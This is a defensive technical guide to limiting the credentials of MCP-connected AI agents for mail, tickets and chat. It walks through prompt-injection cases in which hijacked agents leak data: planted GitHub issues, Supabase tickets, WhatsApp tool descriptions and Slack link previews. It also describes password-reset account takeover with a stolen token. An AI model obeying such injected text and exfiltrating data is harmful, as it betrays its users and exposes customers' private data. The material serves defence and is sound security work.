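# Scoping and rotating credentials for AI agents connected through the Model Context Protocol

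## How an agent gets access to mail, tickets and chat

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and calls tools to carry out a task. The model only produces text, so the program around it has to send the requests that read a mailbox or change a ticket. Each request goes to a service, the third-party system that holds the mail or the tickets, and the service has to accept that the sender is entitled to make it. The program therefore presents a credential, a string of characters that the service can check. If something goes wrong, the damage depends largely on what the credential permits, where it is stored and how long it works.

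Many agents now reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets AI applications find and call tools that other programs offer. The AI company Anthropic released it as open source on 25 November 2024. *Two Years of MCP Builders*, by lead maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), reports more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's software kits in 30 days, up from somewhat over 90 million a month a year before. Downloads include automated builds, so they track development work better than use. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the directory of its Claude assistant lists over 950 MCP servers, which millions of people use daily. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August as in January, though that ratio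 would exaggerate the growth if the January total was small.

MCP is also becoming close to compulsory for agents that use Gmail. Google announced in *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) that its MCP servers for Gmail, Drive, Calendar, Chat and other Workspace products were generally available. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports that from 1 February 2027 Google will enforce a rule that agents must connect through those servers or its command-line tool, while conventional applications may keep using the older interfaces.

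### One request, from the user to the ticket

Suppose a company's support desk runs a single agent that reads the shared support mailbox, updates tickets, and posts notes in a chat channel that the billing team follows. An employee types, "Find the mail from the customer we billed twice, mark her ticket urgent, and let billing know."

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the application that receives this sentence is called the host. According to the MCP documentation, the host creates one MCP client for each MCP server it connects to. The client is the part of the application that calls the tools a server offers, and the server usually calls the service. Our support agent therefore has three clients, one each for the mail, ticket and chat servers.

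The host passes the employee's sentence to the model together with descriptions of the available tools. The model returns a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as a mail search for "billed twice". The mail client turns that request into an MCP message and sends it to the mail server, which queries the mail service and returns the results. The host adds the results to the model's input, and the model picks the next tool. The US National Security Agency (NSA) describes the same sequence for a travel assistant in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), its guidance on securing such systems.

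Since the revision of 28 July 2026, MCP has had no sessions at the protocol level, so each request carries what the server needs to process it. Shortened, and in the format shown in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, the message that marks the ticket urgent might look like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: tickets-mcp.example.com
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
Mcp-Method: tools/call
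Mcp-Name: update_ticket

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"update_ticket",
           "arguments":{"ticket":"4812","priority":"urgent"}}}
```

The model supplied the tool name and the arguments. The client added the `Authorization` header, which the model doesn't need to see.

### Two credentials on one path

The MCP server receives the message above and, instead of forwarding it, sends its own request to the ticket system with its own credential. A single tool call can therefore depend on both the client's token, which grants access to the MCP server, and the server's upstream credential, which grants access to the service.

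The Model Context Protocol's *security considerations* describe the upstream token as separate from the client's, and the specification forbids an MCP server to pass the client's token along. The server must instead obtain its own token for the next hop. Ayesha Dissanayaka, an architect at the identity company WSO2, explains in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (2026) that if servers forwarded the tokens they received, someone could replay a credential from any server it passed through.

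The client's token and the MCP server's credential can differ widely in power, and an employee who connects the agent may only ever see one of them. The token might allow access only to the ticket-reading tools, while the server holds an administrator's key to the whole ticket system. The NSA gives an example from GitHub, the code-hosting service. Users of its MCP server gave the tools blanket access to act on their behalf, so the tools could read and write across private and public repositories, however small the task.

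### OAuth in plain words

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without sharing the password. It involves four parties. The user owns the data or has authority over it. The client is the program that wants access. The resource server holds the data and checks each request. The authorization server asks the user for consent and issues tokens. Dissanayaka compares the authorization server to a passport office and the resource server to a bouncer, who checks the passport and still applies the house rules.

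When the support agent first connects to the mail server, the client opens the authorization server's page in a browser. The employee signs in there, reads which permissions the client is requesting, and approves or declines. If the employee approves, the authorization server sends a short-lived code back through the browser, and the client exchanges it for a token without ever receiving the employee's password. MCP adds steps that let a client and an authorization server find and identify each other when they have not connected before.

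The MCP server is a resource server for the MCP client and checks the client's tokens. It may also be an OAuth client of the mail service, in which case it holds a token and presents it to that service. An employee may therefore have to consent twice, once to let the application use the MCP server and once to let the MCP server use the mailbox.

A person consents when granting access, but as Dissanayaka points out, the agent may then make hundreds of calls in ways the person never pictured when clicking "Approve". Google gave a similar reason for its new rule. Its announcement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*, describes the company's older interfaces as built "for human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent". With an agent, a valid token is evidence that somebody once agreed to a kind of access,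 but OAuth cannot check whether anybody wanted a particular message read or a particular ticket changed.

### Tokens, keys and scopes

An access token is the credential a client sends with each request, and it usually stays valid for minutes or hours. Once it expires, the resource server rejects it and the client needs another. So that the user doesn't have to consent again each time, the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to get new access tokens. The client sends it to the authorization server, never to the resource server. Clients can't count on getting a refresh token, because the Model Context Protocol specification's *Authorization* page leaves that decision to the authorization server.

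A static key is simpler. Someone creates an API key or "personal access token" on the ticket system's settings page and pastes it where the MCP server will look for it. The key works until someone revokes it or it reaches a distant expiry date. Static keys are popular because they don't have to be renewed and don't suddenly stop working, but this also means that a leaked copy may still work months later.

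A scope is a named permission that limits what a token can do. The specification gives "files:read" and "files:write" as examples. If the support agent tries to change a file with a token that only allows reading, the server should refuse with an error that names the missing scope, and the client can then ask the user for wider consent. Many services let the creator of a static key choose its permissions in a similar way, though people tend to choose once, in a hurry, and leave the permissions unchanged.

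The word "Bearer" in the request above means that the token works for whoever holds it. Before acting on the request, an MCP server must check that the token is valid, has not expired, and names that server as its audience, meaning the authorization server issued the token for use there. It also checks that the token's scopes allow the requested action. None of these checks identifies the sender, so a copy that someone finds in a log file and sends from anywhere else will pass whenever the original would.

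### Local and remote MCP servers

How much of OAuth applies depends on where the MCP server runs. A local server runs on the same machine as the host, which starts it and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output (the "stdio" transport). Under the specification, such servers should not use OAuth and should take their credentials from the environment instead. In practice this mostly means environment variables, which a program receives when it starts, and very often the value is a static key. A remote server accepts HTTP requests over the network and typically serves many clients at once. It has to tell its callers apart, and can use OAuth to do so.

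| Where the MCP server runs | What the client presents to it | What it presents to the service |
|---|---|---|
| On the user's own machine | Usually nothing, since the host started the program | A key or token from its environment |
| Remotely, under a third party | An access token for that MCP server, or nothing if the operator left authorization out | A separate token or key |
| Remotely, under the vendor of the service | An access token for the vendor's MCP server | Whatever the vendor uses internally, out of the customer's hands |

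The middle row, a remote server run by a third party, deserves the most suspicion. A third party that runs a mail server for a thousand companies may hold upstream credentials for a thousand mailboxes, and an intruder there could reach them without attacking each company separately. A local server usually holds one person's credentials, but that person's laptop is rarely as well guarded as a data centre, and other programs on it may be able to read the same environment variables or the file that sets them.

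The MCP specification makes authorization optional and only recommends that HTTP servers that support it follow the specification's OAuth rules. In May 2026, the NSA found that many implementations omit authentication entirely, and that those that have it often don't distinguish between reading, creating, changing and deleting.

If the support desk's remote ticket server requires no token from its callers but holds a valid key to the ticket system, anyone who can reach the server's address can read and change tickets with the company's key, without ever seeing it. Authentication therefore needs checking on both connections, from the caller to the server and from the server to the ticket system.

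### The hijacked agent and the stolen token

A support mailbox accepts text from anybody, and the agent reads what arrives. This exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which text the agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a message might open with an ordinary complaint, then tell any automated assistant to look up other customers' tickets and copy them into a reply. The model receives the employee's request, the tool descriptions and the customer's mail as one run of text and cannot reliably tell which parts it should take instructions from, so it may comply.

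Attackers can reach an agent through tool descriptions as well as mail. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an application to a trusted MCP server for WhatsApp and to a malicious MCP server. The malicious server's tool description alone made the application leak WhatsApp messages, even though the two servers were not connected to each other. The description was harmless at installation and changed only after the second use, so a review at installation would not have revealed the attack.

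A hijacked agent misuses its own valid access, so every request comes from the expected client with a genuine token. The harm it can do depends on which tools it has. For example, according to *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026), Google's Gmail server lets an agent search mail, read threads, apply labels and create drafts, but the tools for sending, replying and forwarding require partner access. Without that access, a hijacked agent that can reach the mailbox only through this server could read all the mail and leave a misleading draft for an employee to send, but could not send it itself. Where sending is possible, Google's servers require the user to confirm first, according to Help Net Security.

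An agent can do more than its list of tools suggests, because it can combine them. The support agent can read a mailbox and post to a channel, so it can copy a customer's email into the channel, even if neither server permits anything alarming alone. In the GitHub case, the dangerous combination was reading private repositories and writing to public ones. Some tools are also so general that they hardly limit the agent. An agent with a terminal can run any program that the machine and its account allow.

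An attacker who copies a token can use it directly, without having to deceive the model or stay within the agent's tool list. The attacker is limited only by the token's scopes, audience and remaining life, and by any other conditions the service imposes, such as permitted network addresses. For example, if a ticket server offers tools to read and update tickets, but its upstream key also permits deleting them, an attacker who hijacks the agent cannot delete tickets because no tool does that, while one who steals the key can delete them all.

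A thief's access depends on which of the two credentials they have. The client's token gives access only to the MCP server, provided the server checks the token's audience, so the thief can use roughly the same tools as the agent. However, the thief may be able to bypass user confirmations. When an MCP server needs an answer from the user during a call, it returns a request for input, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. A thief who runs a different client can attach the answer without asking anyone, unless the service obtains the confirmation through its own channel.

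Hijacked agents and stolen credentials call for different remedies. Removing the chat-posting tool restrains a hijacked agent but doesn't stop someone who has the chat service's key. Short lifetimes and prompt revocation (ending a credential before it would expire) cut off a thief, but a hijacked agent can continue because it receives new tokens as usual. Narrow scopes help in both cases. Hijacking can also lead to theft. If one of the agent's tools can read the file or environment variable that contains a key, injected text can direct the agent to send that key to the attacker, who then no longer needs the agent.

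## Estimating the damage with read-only and read-write access

The blast radius of a connection is everything an attacker could read, change or send with its credentials. A team can estimate it before connecting anything. The team lists every credential that the agent or its MCP servers will hold, including upstream keys that employees never see. Beside each one, it writes what the credential can read, what it can change and whom it can send to, with rough counts. It then notes which outsiders can write text that the agent will read, and which changes are reversible. Finally, it reviews the whole list, because an agent may be able to do harm by combining two credentials that seem harmless separately.

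The counts should cover everything the credential permits, even if the job needs very little of it. A support worker with access to 10,000 tickets might open a few dozen a day. An agent with the same access can go through all of them in a single task, as Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) point out in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*.

Instructions in the prompt shouldn't lower the estimate either. Millstone and colleagues ran agents on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two widely used ticket systems, sometimes with attackers who adapted to the agent's answers. When only a prompt restrained the agent, protected data reached the model or its answer, or a forbidden change went through, in 57.6% of trials. When a filter outside the model checked every request and response, the rate was 0.2%, but the agents completed only 60.9% of their tasks, compared with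 79.1% under the prompt alone. The researchers' employer, Redpanda Data, runs a production version of the filter, so they have an interest in the result. Still, a failure rate above half is reason enough to count only limits enforced outside the model.

The potential damage also depends on whose data a permission covers. In Microsoft 365, a delegated permission lets a program reach what the signed-in user can reach. An application permission works without a signed-in user and may cover every mailbox in the organization. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) found that many third-party apps request organization-wide access. The researchers could obtain both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069 of more than 8,000 apps, and for some of those they first had to install the app in a test organization. A team that can't find an app's permission list can also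 install it in a test organization before giving it access to real mail.

### What read-only access prevents

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 public MCP tools and used download counts to approximate their use. The share of use that went to tools that change things, such as by editing files or sending mail, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Teams therefore usually have to choose read-only access deliberately.

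The table below compares read-only and read-write access. It assumes that a read-write agent has tools to send and label mail, update tickets and post in chat, and that its token also permits deletion, although none of its tools can delete anything. Nobody can undo a disclosure, so the last column covers only changes and sent messages.

| Access | Failure | Read | Changed | Sent | Undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
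| Mail, read-only | Either | Every message in reach | Nothing | Nothing by mail | Nothing to undo |
| Mail, read-write | Hijacked agent | Every message in reach | Labels and drafts | Mail to anyone, in the mailbox's name | Labels and drafts, but not sent mail |
| Mail, read-write | Stolen token | Every message in reach | Labels, drafts, deletions | Mail to anyone, in the mailbox's name | Deletions, if a trash folder or backup still holds the mail |
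| Tickets, read-only | Either | Every ticket in reach | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Tickets, read-write | Hijacked agent | Every ticket in reach | Status, priority, text | Replies, if the system mails them to customers | Edits, from the ticket's history, but not replies |
| Tickets, read-write | Stolen token | Every ticket in reach | Status, priority, text, deletions | Replies, if the system mails them to customers | Deletions, only from a backup |
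| Chat, read-only | Either | Every channel in reach | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Chat, read-write | Hijacked agent | Every channel in reach | Nothing already posted | Posts in the agent's name | Posts, though people may have read them |
| Chat, read-write | Stolen token | Every channel in reach | The agent's earlier posts | Posts in the agent's name | Deleted posts, only from an export or backup |

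Read-only access rules out some of the most damaging outcomes. An attacker can't delete the mailbox, write to customers as the company, or open a false ticket asking billing for a refund. Read-only access also stops the agent from spreading the attack through that service. An agent that can send mail could pass the injected text to colleagues whose agents read their inboxes, and each of those agents might do the same.

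The access limit has to be in the token, because the list of tools can change. The official GitHub server offers more than 90 tools, some of which delete files or logs, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), and nearly all hosts accept new tools while running. If a server added a deletion tool, an agent with a read-only token could call it, but the service would reject the request.

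### What read-only access still discloses

A thief with a stolen read-only mail token can take over the mailbox owner's accounts on other services. The thief requests a password reset on a site where the owner has an account, reads the reset link in the mailbox, and can then take over the account unless the site asks for a second proof of identity. Read-only access to the mailbox has then led to write access on the other site. The thief can't delete the reset message, so the owner has some chance of noticing. If the attacker has hijacked an agent instead of stealing its token, the agent can also read the link, but it needs some way to send it to the attacker before it expires.

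Mailboxes and tickets also hold credentials that people have pasted into them. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) lists OAuth tokens, private messages and reset emails among the things an attacker could extract through a Gmail server. Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025) reports that after thieves copied support cases from Cloudflare, a network company, in 2025, it searched the text and found 104 of its own API tokens. Cloudflare says it doesn't ask customers for secrets, but they may paste keys or logs into a case while troubleshooting.

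Such secrets are common and often serious. About 28% of the leaks that GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding exposed credentials, recorded in 2025 were entirely outside source code, in tools such as Slack and Jira. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GitGuardian rated as critical 56.7% of the secrets found only in these collaboration tools, compared with 43.7% of incidents confined to code. Cloudflare ran its search after the theft, but a team can run the same search before it connects the agent and replace any secrets it finds.

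### Why tokens have to be judged together

The support agent can copy a customer's mail into a chat channel using a read-only mail token and a post-only chat token, so narrowing each token separately doesn't prevent this. The taxonomy *MCP-38* (2026) makes the general point that whoever manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of all its tools.

An agent that may post only to one private Slack channel can still leak data to an outsider. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes how this can happen through Anthropic's Slack MCP server, which Anthropic no longer maintains. When somebody posts a link, Slack fetches the page to show a preview. If a hijacked agent posts a link with private text in its address, Slack's request for the page sends that text to whoever runs the site.

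A tool that fetches web pages can leak in the same way, even though it appears only to read. Each request sends a URL to an outside server, and the URL can contain data.

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gave this kind of combination a name in June 2025. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three capabilities that an agent should not have at the same time:

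- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

With all three, a prompt injection can make the agent fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. Willison warns that MCP makes it easy to create this combination by accident, because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources. A vendor can fix vulnerabilities in its own product, but it can't control which other tools a user connects.

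A mailbox provides two of the three capabilities by itself, since it holds private correspondence and accepts text from strangers. Any tool that can send data out provides the third.

Reviewing each tool separately would miss most of these cases. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers and confirmed that 1,062 of them could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. All but 19 could do only one of the three, and two could do all three. The researchers then built ten chains of three tools each, nine of them from tools chosen at random across different servers. When the code editor Cursor was set to run tools without asking, nine of the ten chains leaked data in at least one of ten attempts. Mail and other communication servers most often provided the means of sending data out, followed by project management and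 collaboration servers, and a support agent needs both kinds.

Data can also leak without an attack. Millstone and colleagues note that an agent may read a secret in one system and include it in an ordinary message to another because it seemed relevant to the task.

Removing one of the three capabilities breaks the attack, and Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. But some ways of sending data out are easy to overlook, and Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes two such cases from 2026. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send mail to the user's own inbox without approval, and images in those messages could carry data to an outside server when the user opened them. Anthropic had restricted which addresses Claude's web-fetching tool could visit, but a researcher still got it to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through the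 sequence of links it followed. Anthropic has since fixed that flaw.

A thief with a stolen token doesn't need the trifecta. The service sends data straight to the thief, so a stolen read-only token is dangerous even if the agent it came from had no way to send data out.

### Three demonstrations from 2025

#### GitHub

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that the security company staged against its own test account in May 2025. The agent, Claude 4 Opus in Anthropic's desktop application, had access to the account's public and private repositories on GitHub. Anyone on GitHub can open an issue (a report or request) on a public repository, and the researchers put their instructions in one. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the planted text, collected information from the private repositories, and published it in a pull request (a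 proposed code change) that anyone could read. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the agent from reading anything private. A token that could read every repository but write to none would have blocked the pull request, but the private text would still have reached the model, which could have sent it out through any other outbound tool. Limiting the repositories is therefore the better protection in this case, and Invariant Labs recommends it. The company also recommends restricting the agent to one repository per session, using a rule available through its own product.

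Invariant Labs said that GitHub couldn't fix the problem alone, because the server's code was working as intended. GitHub has nevertheless made the attack harder. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began to scan tool calls to public repositories and block those that contain secrets, though this wouldn't have caught a leaked salary. In December, GitHub (2025) let users switch on individual tools, began stripping hidden text from issues and pull requests, and added a "lockdown mode" that withholds public-repository content written by people who don't have write access. Lockdown mode addresses this attack directly, but the user has to turn it on.

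Such a filter can also have bugs. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* lists a 2026 flaw in which a server shared by several users ran everyone's lockdown checks with the first user's credentials. A token without access to private repositories would have kept those repositories inaccessible even if the filter failed.

#### Supabase

Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025) describes an attack, devised by the security firm General Analysis, on data stored with the database provider Supabase. A developer asks the agent in Cursor to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains instructions from an attacker posing as a customer. The agent's database credential, `service_role`, is exempt from row-level security, the rules that determine which rows each user may see. The agent follows the attacker's instructions, reads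 private data elsewhere in the database, and writes it into a field that the attacker can see.

The attack came in and sent data out through the ticket system, so it needed no mail or chat tool. A read-only credential would have stopped the agent from writing the data back. A credential limited to the ticket table would have stopped the agent from accessing any other table, even if it had another way to send data.

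Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported a leak through MCP and that row-level security had stayed in force. It also acknowledged that the server in this case ran with higher privileges. The row-level security rules were therefore on but didn't apply to the agent's credential.

Supabase had also tried wrapping query results in warnings that told the model not to follow instructions inside them, but found that this only reduced the risk. The company offers a read-only mode, a setting that limits the server to one project, and a choice of tool groups, but it says that prompt injection remains the main concern even in read-only mode. Its strongest advice is to keep agents away from production data. Supabase's current documentation for the server recommends using read-only mode and the single-project setting by default, and warns that without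 the project setting the server can reach every project in the organization.

A support agent can't follow the advice about production data, because live tickets are its job. It can follow the rest.

#### WhatsApp

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes both the WhatsApp attack in the NSA's account, which used a malicious second server, and a simpler version without one. In both, the agent's connection let it read the user's messages and send new ones. In the first, a tool description contained instructions to redirect an outgoing message and attach the chat history. In the simpler version, the attacker only had to send the user a WhatsApp message. The agent read the planted text when it listed recent chats, then included the user's contacts in the next message it sent. Invariant Labs found this version harder to achieve, perhaps because models give less weight to tool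 results than to tool descriptions.

The applications asked the user to confirm each message, but this gave little protection. The confirmation window showed an unfamiliar phone number and what seemed to be a short greeting, while the stolen text was out of sight to the right. Willison reports on a larger test by Anthropic, in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests, and only 13.6% refused it. A team should therefore be cautious about lowering its damage estimate on the grounds that a person will approve each step.

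If the agent couldn't send messages, it couldn't have leaked anything through WhatsApp in either version. If it needed to send them, a fixed list of recipients would have blocked messages to the attacker's number. An agent that could read only chosen chats would never have seen a stranger's message.

According to DEV.co, the project's documentation now warns about the lethal trifecta. DEV.co also notes that the server keeps decrypted messages in an ordinary database file. Anyone who copied that file would have the messages without needing a token.

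#### How far newer models change the picture

All three demonstrations date from 2025, and models have become much harder to hijack since then. Even in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 were often hijacked. In a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in the automatic mode of Anthropic's coding tool. Willison called for more independent confirmation and wasn't sure how the tool could catch a malicious software package that the agent runs as part of a normal task.

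Better models make attacks less likely to succeed, but they don't reduce what an attacker gets from a successful one. They also don't help when a token is stolen, since the thief doesn't use the model. The result applies to particular models in a particular tool, and a support desk may well run a cheaper model in an application without those defences.

### A worked example for the support agent

Suppose the company has 200 employees, each with 20,000 emails, and a shared support mailbox with 30,000. Its ticket system holds 60,000 tickets in 12 projects, 18,000 of them in the support project. It has 300 chat channels, and eight people belong to the billing channel. Each employee has 15 accounts on other services whose passwords can be reset by email, and six company accounts can be reset through the support mailbox. These numbers are invented, but a real team could get its own from the administrator's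 pages in an hour or two.

Before its access is narrowed, the agent has an organization-wide permission to read, send and delete mail, an administrator's key to the ticket system, and a chat token that can read and post in every channel. Afterward, it can only read the support mailbox, read and update tickets in the support project, and post to the billing channel without reading it.

| What an attacker could reach | Before | After |
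|---|---|---|
| Mail messages to read | 4,030,000 | 30,000 |
| Mailboxes to send from | 201 | 0 |
| Tickets to read or change | 60,000 | 18,000 |
| Tickets to delete | 60,000 | 0 |
| Chat channels to read | 300 | 0 |
| Chat channels to post in | 300 | 1 |
| Outside accounts open to a password reset | 3,006 | 6 |

The first row comes from 200 × 20,000 + 30,000 messages, and the last from 200 × 15 + 6 accounts. The amount of readable mail falls by more than 99%, mainly because the original permission covered the whole company. The number of tickets falls by only 70%, because the agent needs the support project to do its job.

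The table shows what all three credentials permit together, but a thief who steals only the mail token gets 30,000 messages and no tickets. A hijacked agent can reach both the 30,000 messages and the 18,000 tickets in one task, but the attacker still needs a way to get them out. The billing channel might provide one if it includes outside guests or shows link previews. The ticket system provides another if an "update" can include a reply to the customer. An attacker could then open a ticket, hijack the agent through it, and receive other customers' data in the reply.

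The employee's request in the earlier example only needed the ticket marked urgent. If the agent's ticket tool can change the priority and status but can't write text, a hijacked agent can no longer send customer data through a ticket. The ticket token may still allow replies, so someone who steals it could send false answers to customers. The operator should check before connecting whether the service can issue a token without that permission.

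The team can reduce the remaining figures without changing the permissions. Moving the six company accounts to a recovery address that the agent can't read reduces the last row to zero. If the support mailbox receives 100 messages a day, moving everything older than 90 days to an archive that the token can't access leaves about 9,000 readable messages.

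## Choosing the narrowest permissions each service offers

The damage estimate shows a team which access it would like to withhold. A token can carry only the scopes that the service defines, so the team can withhold that access only if the service offers scopes that exclude it. In *Less is more*, Ussery (2026), an engineer at Slack, describes a quick check that also works for other services. The developer lists every scope the app requests, names the feature that uses each one, removes any scope without a feature, and looks for narrower versions of the rest. Ussery warns about scopes that developers added while testing or requested in case a later feature needed them.

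### What five services offer

The table gives the narrowest permission for each kind of action in Gmail, Outlook, Slack, GitHub and the ticket system Jira. Programs access Outlook mail through Microsoft Graph, the common interface to Microsoft 365.

| Service | Read | Draft | Send or post | Delete | Limit to one mailbox, channel, project or repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | `gmail.readonly`, or `gmail.metadata` for headers and labels only | `gmail.compose`, which also sends | `gmail.send` | `gmail.modify` for the trash, full access for immediate permanent deletion | One account, but not part of its mailbox |
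| Outlook | `Mail.Read`, or `Mail.ReadBasic` without bodies and attachments | `Mail.ReadWrite`, which also reads, edits and deletes | `Mail.Send` | `Mail.ReadWrite` | The signed-in user's mailbox, or mailboxes an administrator selects |
| Slack | `channels:history` (public channels), `groups:history` (private ones) | No separate scope | `chat:write` | `chat:write`, for the agent's own posts | Channels the app has joined, with a bot token |
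| GitHub | "Issues: read" | No separate permission | "Issues: write" | "Issues: write" for comments, "Contents: write" for files | Selected repositories, with a fine-grained token |
| Jira | `read:issue:jira` | No separate scope | `write:comment:jira` to comment, `write:issue:jira` to edit | `delete:issue:jira` | Only through the account's project permissions |

Google and Microsoft group mail permissions differently. Google's `gmail.compose` scope covers both drafting and sending, so a thief with that token can write to anyone in the owner's name but can't read the inbox. Microsoft's `Mail.ReadWrite` lets an agent draft, read, edit and delete mail, but sending requires a separate permission, `Mail.Send`. The MCP server described in Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP* requests only the first of these to create drafts, so a person has to send each draft from Outlook. To restrict a Gmail agent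 in the same way, something other than the token has to block sending.

A Gmail agent that reads and drafts mail should request `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose` rather than `gmail.modify`, which would also let it relabel messages and move them to the trash. An agent that sorts mail needs `gmail.modify`, even though that scope also permits sending, because `gmail.labels` lets it manage the list of labels but not attach them to messages.

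If an agent can sort mail using only the sender and subject, it can use `gmail.metadata` or `Mail.ReadBasic`. Both leave out the message body, where password-reset links are, but they still expose the one-time codes that some sites put in the subject line.

In Slack, an app's access depends largely on the kind of token it uses. A bot token belongs to the app, and its `channels:history` scope covers public channels to which somebody has added the app, according to Slack's *channels:history scope*. To post in public channels it hasn't been added to, the app needs an extra scope, `chat:write.public`. To post the billing notes in our example, it therefore needs only `chat:write` and an invitation to the billing channel. It should not also have `channels:join`, which would let it add itself to public channels.

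Slack's own MCP server uses user tokens instead, so the agent posts as the user and can access that user's conversations. It has separate read scopes for public channels, private channels, group messages and direct messages, but none can be limited to a single channel.

GitHub's older "classic" tokens have a `repo` scope that gives read and write access to every repository the user can reach. Classic tokens have no read-only equivalent for private repositories. With a fine-grained token, the user chooses repositories from one owner and sets read or write access separately for issues, code and other areas. The token can also read any public repository.

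Jira has classic scopes and newer granular ones. The classic `write:jira-work` scope allows creating, editing and deleting tickets and posting comments. The granular scopes separate these actions, but Atlassian, Jira's maker, has long recommended the classic ones, so a developer who follows that advice gets a scope that permits deletion as well as editing. Jira accepts a request only if both the scope and the account's permissions in that project allow it.

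Services also change the scopes they offer, and older connections don't always benefit. In February 2026, Slack replaced the single `search:read` scope on one of its search methods with narrower ones (Slack, 2026). Each review of a connection is a good time to compare the agent's scopes with the current documentation.

### When the scopes are too broad

No Gmail scope limits access to a single label or to the last 90 days of mail. The simplest remedy is to give the agent a mailbox that contains only what it needs. A company can route customer mail to a separate support account, or forward invoices to an address that only the agent reads. `gmail.readonly` still covers everything in the account, but the account now holds little besides the mail the agent needs. Nobody should use that address to register for other services, because the agent could then read their password reset emails.

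Google also lets an administrator authorize a service account (an account for a program) to act as any user in the organization. This "domain-wide delegation" is convenient for a backup product, but it would give a support agent that needs only one mailbox access to every mailbox in the organization.

Microsoft's application permissions also cover every mailbox unless an administrator limits them. Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* explains how to do this in Exchange Online, the mail system behind Outlook. The administrator registers the agent's identity, defines a set of mailboxes and assigns the agent a role over that set. For the support mailbox, the commands might look like this:

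```
New-ServicePrincipal -AppId APP_ID -ObjectId OBJECT_ID
  -DisplayName "Support agent"

New-ManagementScope -Name "Support mailbox"
  -RecipientRestrictionFilter "CustomAttribute1 -eq 'support-agent'"

New-ManagementRoleAssignment -App OBJECT_ID
  -Role "Application Mail.Read" -CustomResourceScope "Support mailbox"

Test-ServicePrincipalAuthorization -Identity OBJECT_ID
  -Resource director@example.com
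```

Each command goes on one line. The filter selects mailboxes on which the administrator has set a custom attribute to "support-agent". The last command should show that the director's mailbox is out of scope.

The test command can wrongly report the director's mailbox as out of scope because it ignores grants in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system. If somebody earlier granted the agent `Mail.Read` for the whole organization there, that grant adds to the narrower one and the agent can still read every mailbox. The administrator has to remove the older grant, wait up to two hours for the change to reach an active app, and then try to read a message from the director's mailbox with the agent's real token.

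Some limits aren't among the permissions that any of these services offer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes several levels at which an agent's privileges can be too broad, including the tools it sees, the arguments it may pass and the amount of data it gets back. The `gmail.send` scope, for example, lets an agent send email but doesn't restrict the recipient.

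A filtering MCP server can add that restriction. It holds the broad token, accepts only recipients on a list, and can remove reset links from messages before the model reads them. Glama's *Slack MCP Server* describes a simple version, a setting that restricts the message-sending tools to listed channels. The setting allows all channels until somebody fills in the list. The filter also has to be outside the agent's control, because an agent that can edit the server's settings can remove the restriction.

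### The employee's access or the agent's own account

An agent can act with an employee's delegated access or through its own account. Teams often choose whichever is quicker to set up, but the choice affects what the agent can reach, what the logs record and what happens when the employee leaves.

Delegated access is limited to what the employee can reach, which may still be a lot. `Mail.Read.Shared`, for example, covers every shared mailbox the employee can open, and a support manager who has changed jobs within the company three times may have access to a dozen. A new Jira or Slack account can start with almost no access, and an administrator can then add one project or one channel. An application permission in Microsoft 365, by contrast, starts with access to the whole organization.

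When several people use an agent that has its own account, the service checks only the agent's permissions. An employee who isn't allowed to open legal tickets could therefore get a summary of them from the agent, if the agent's account can open them. Delegated access avoids this because the service applies each employee's own limits. It is the better choice for a personal assistant that reads its owner's mail, while a separate account suits a shared agent whose users are all entitled to the same data.

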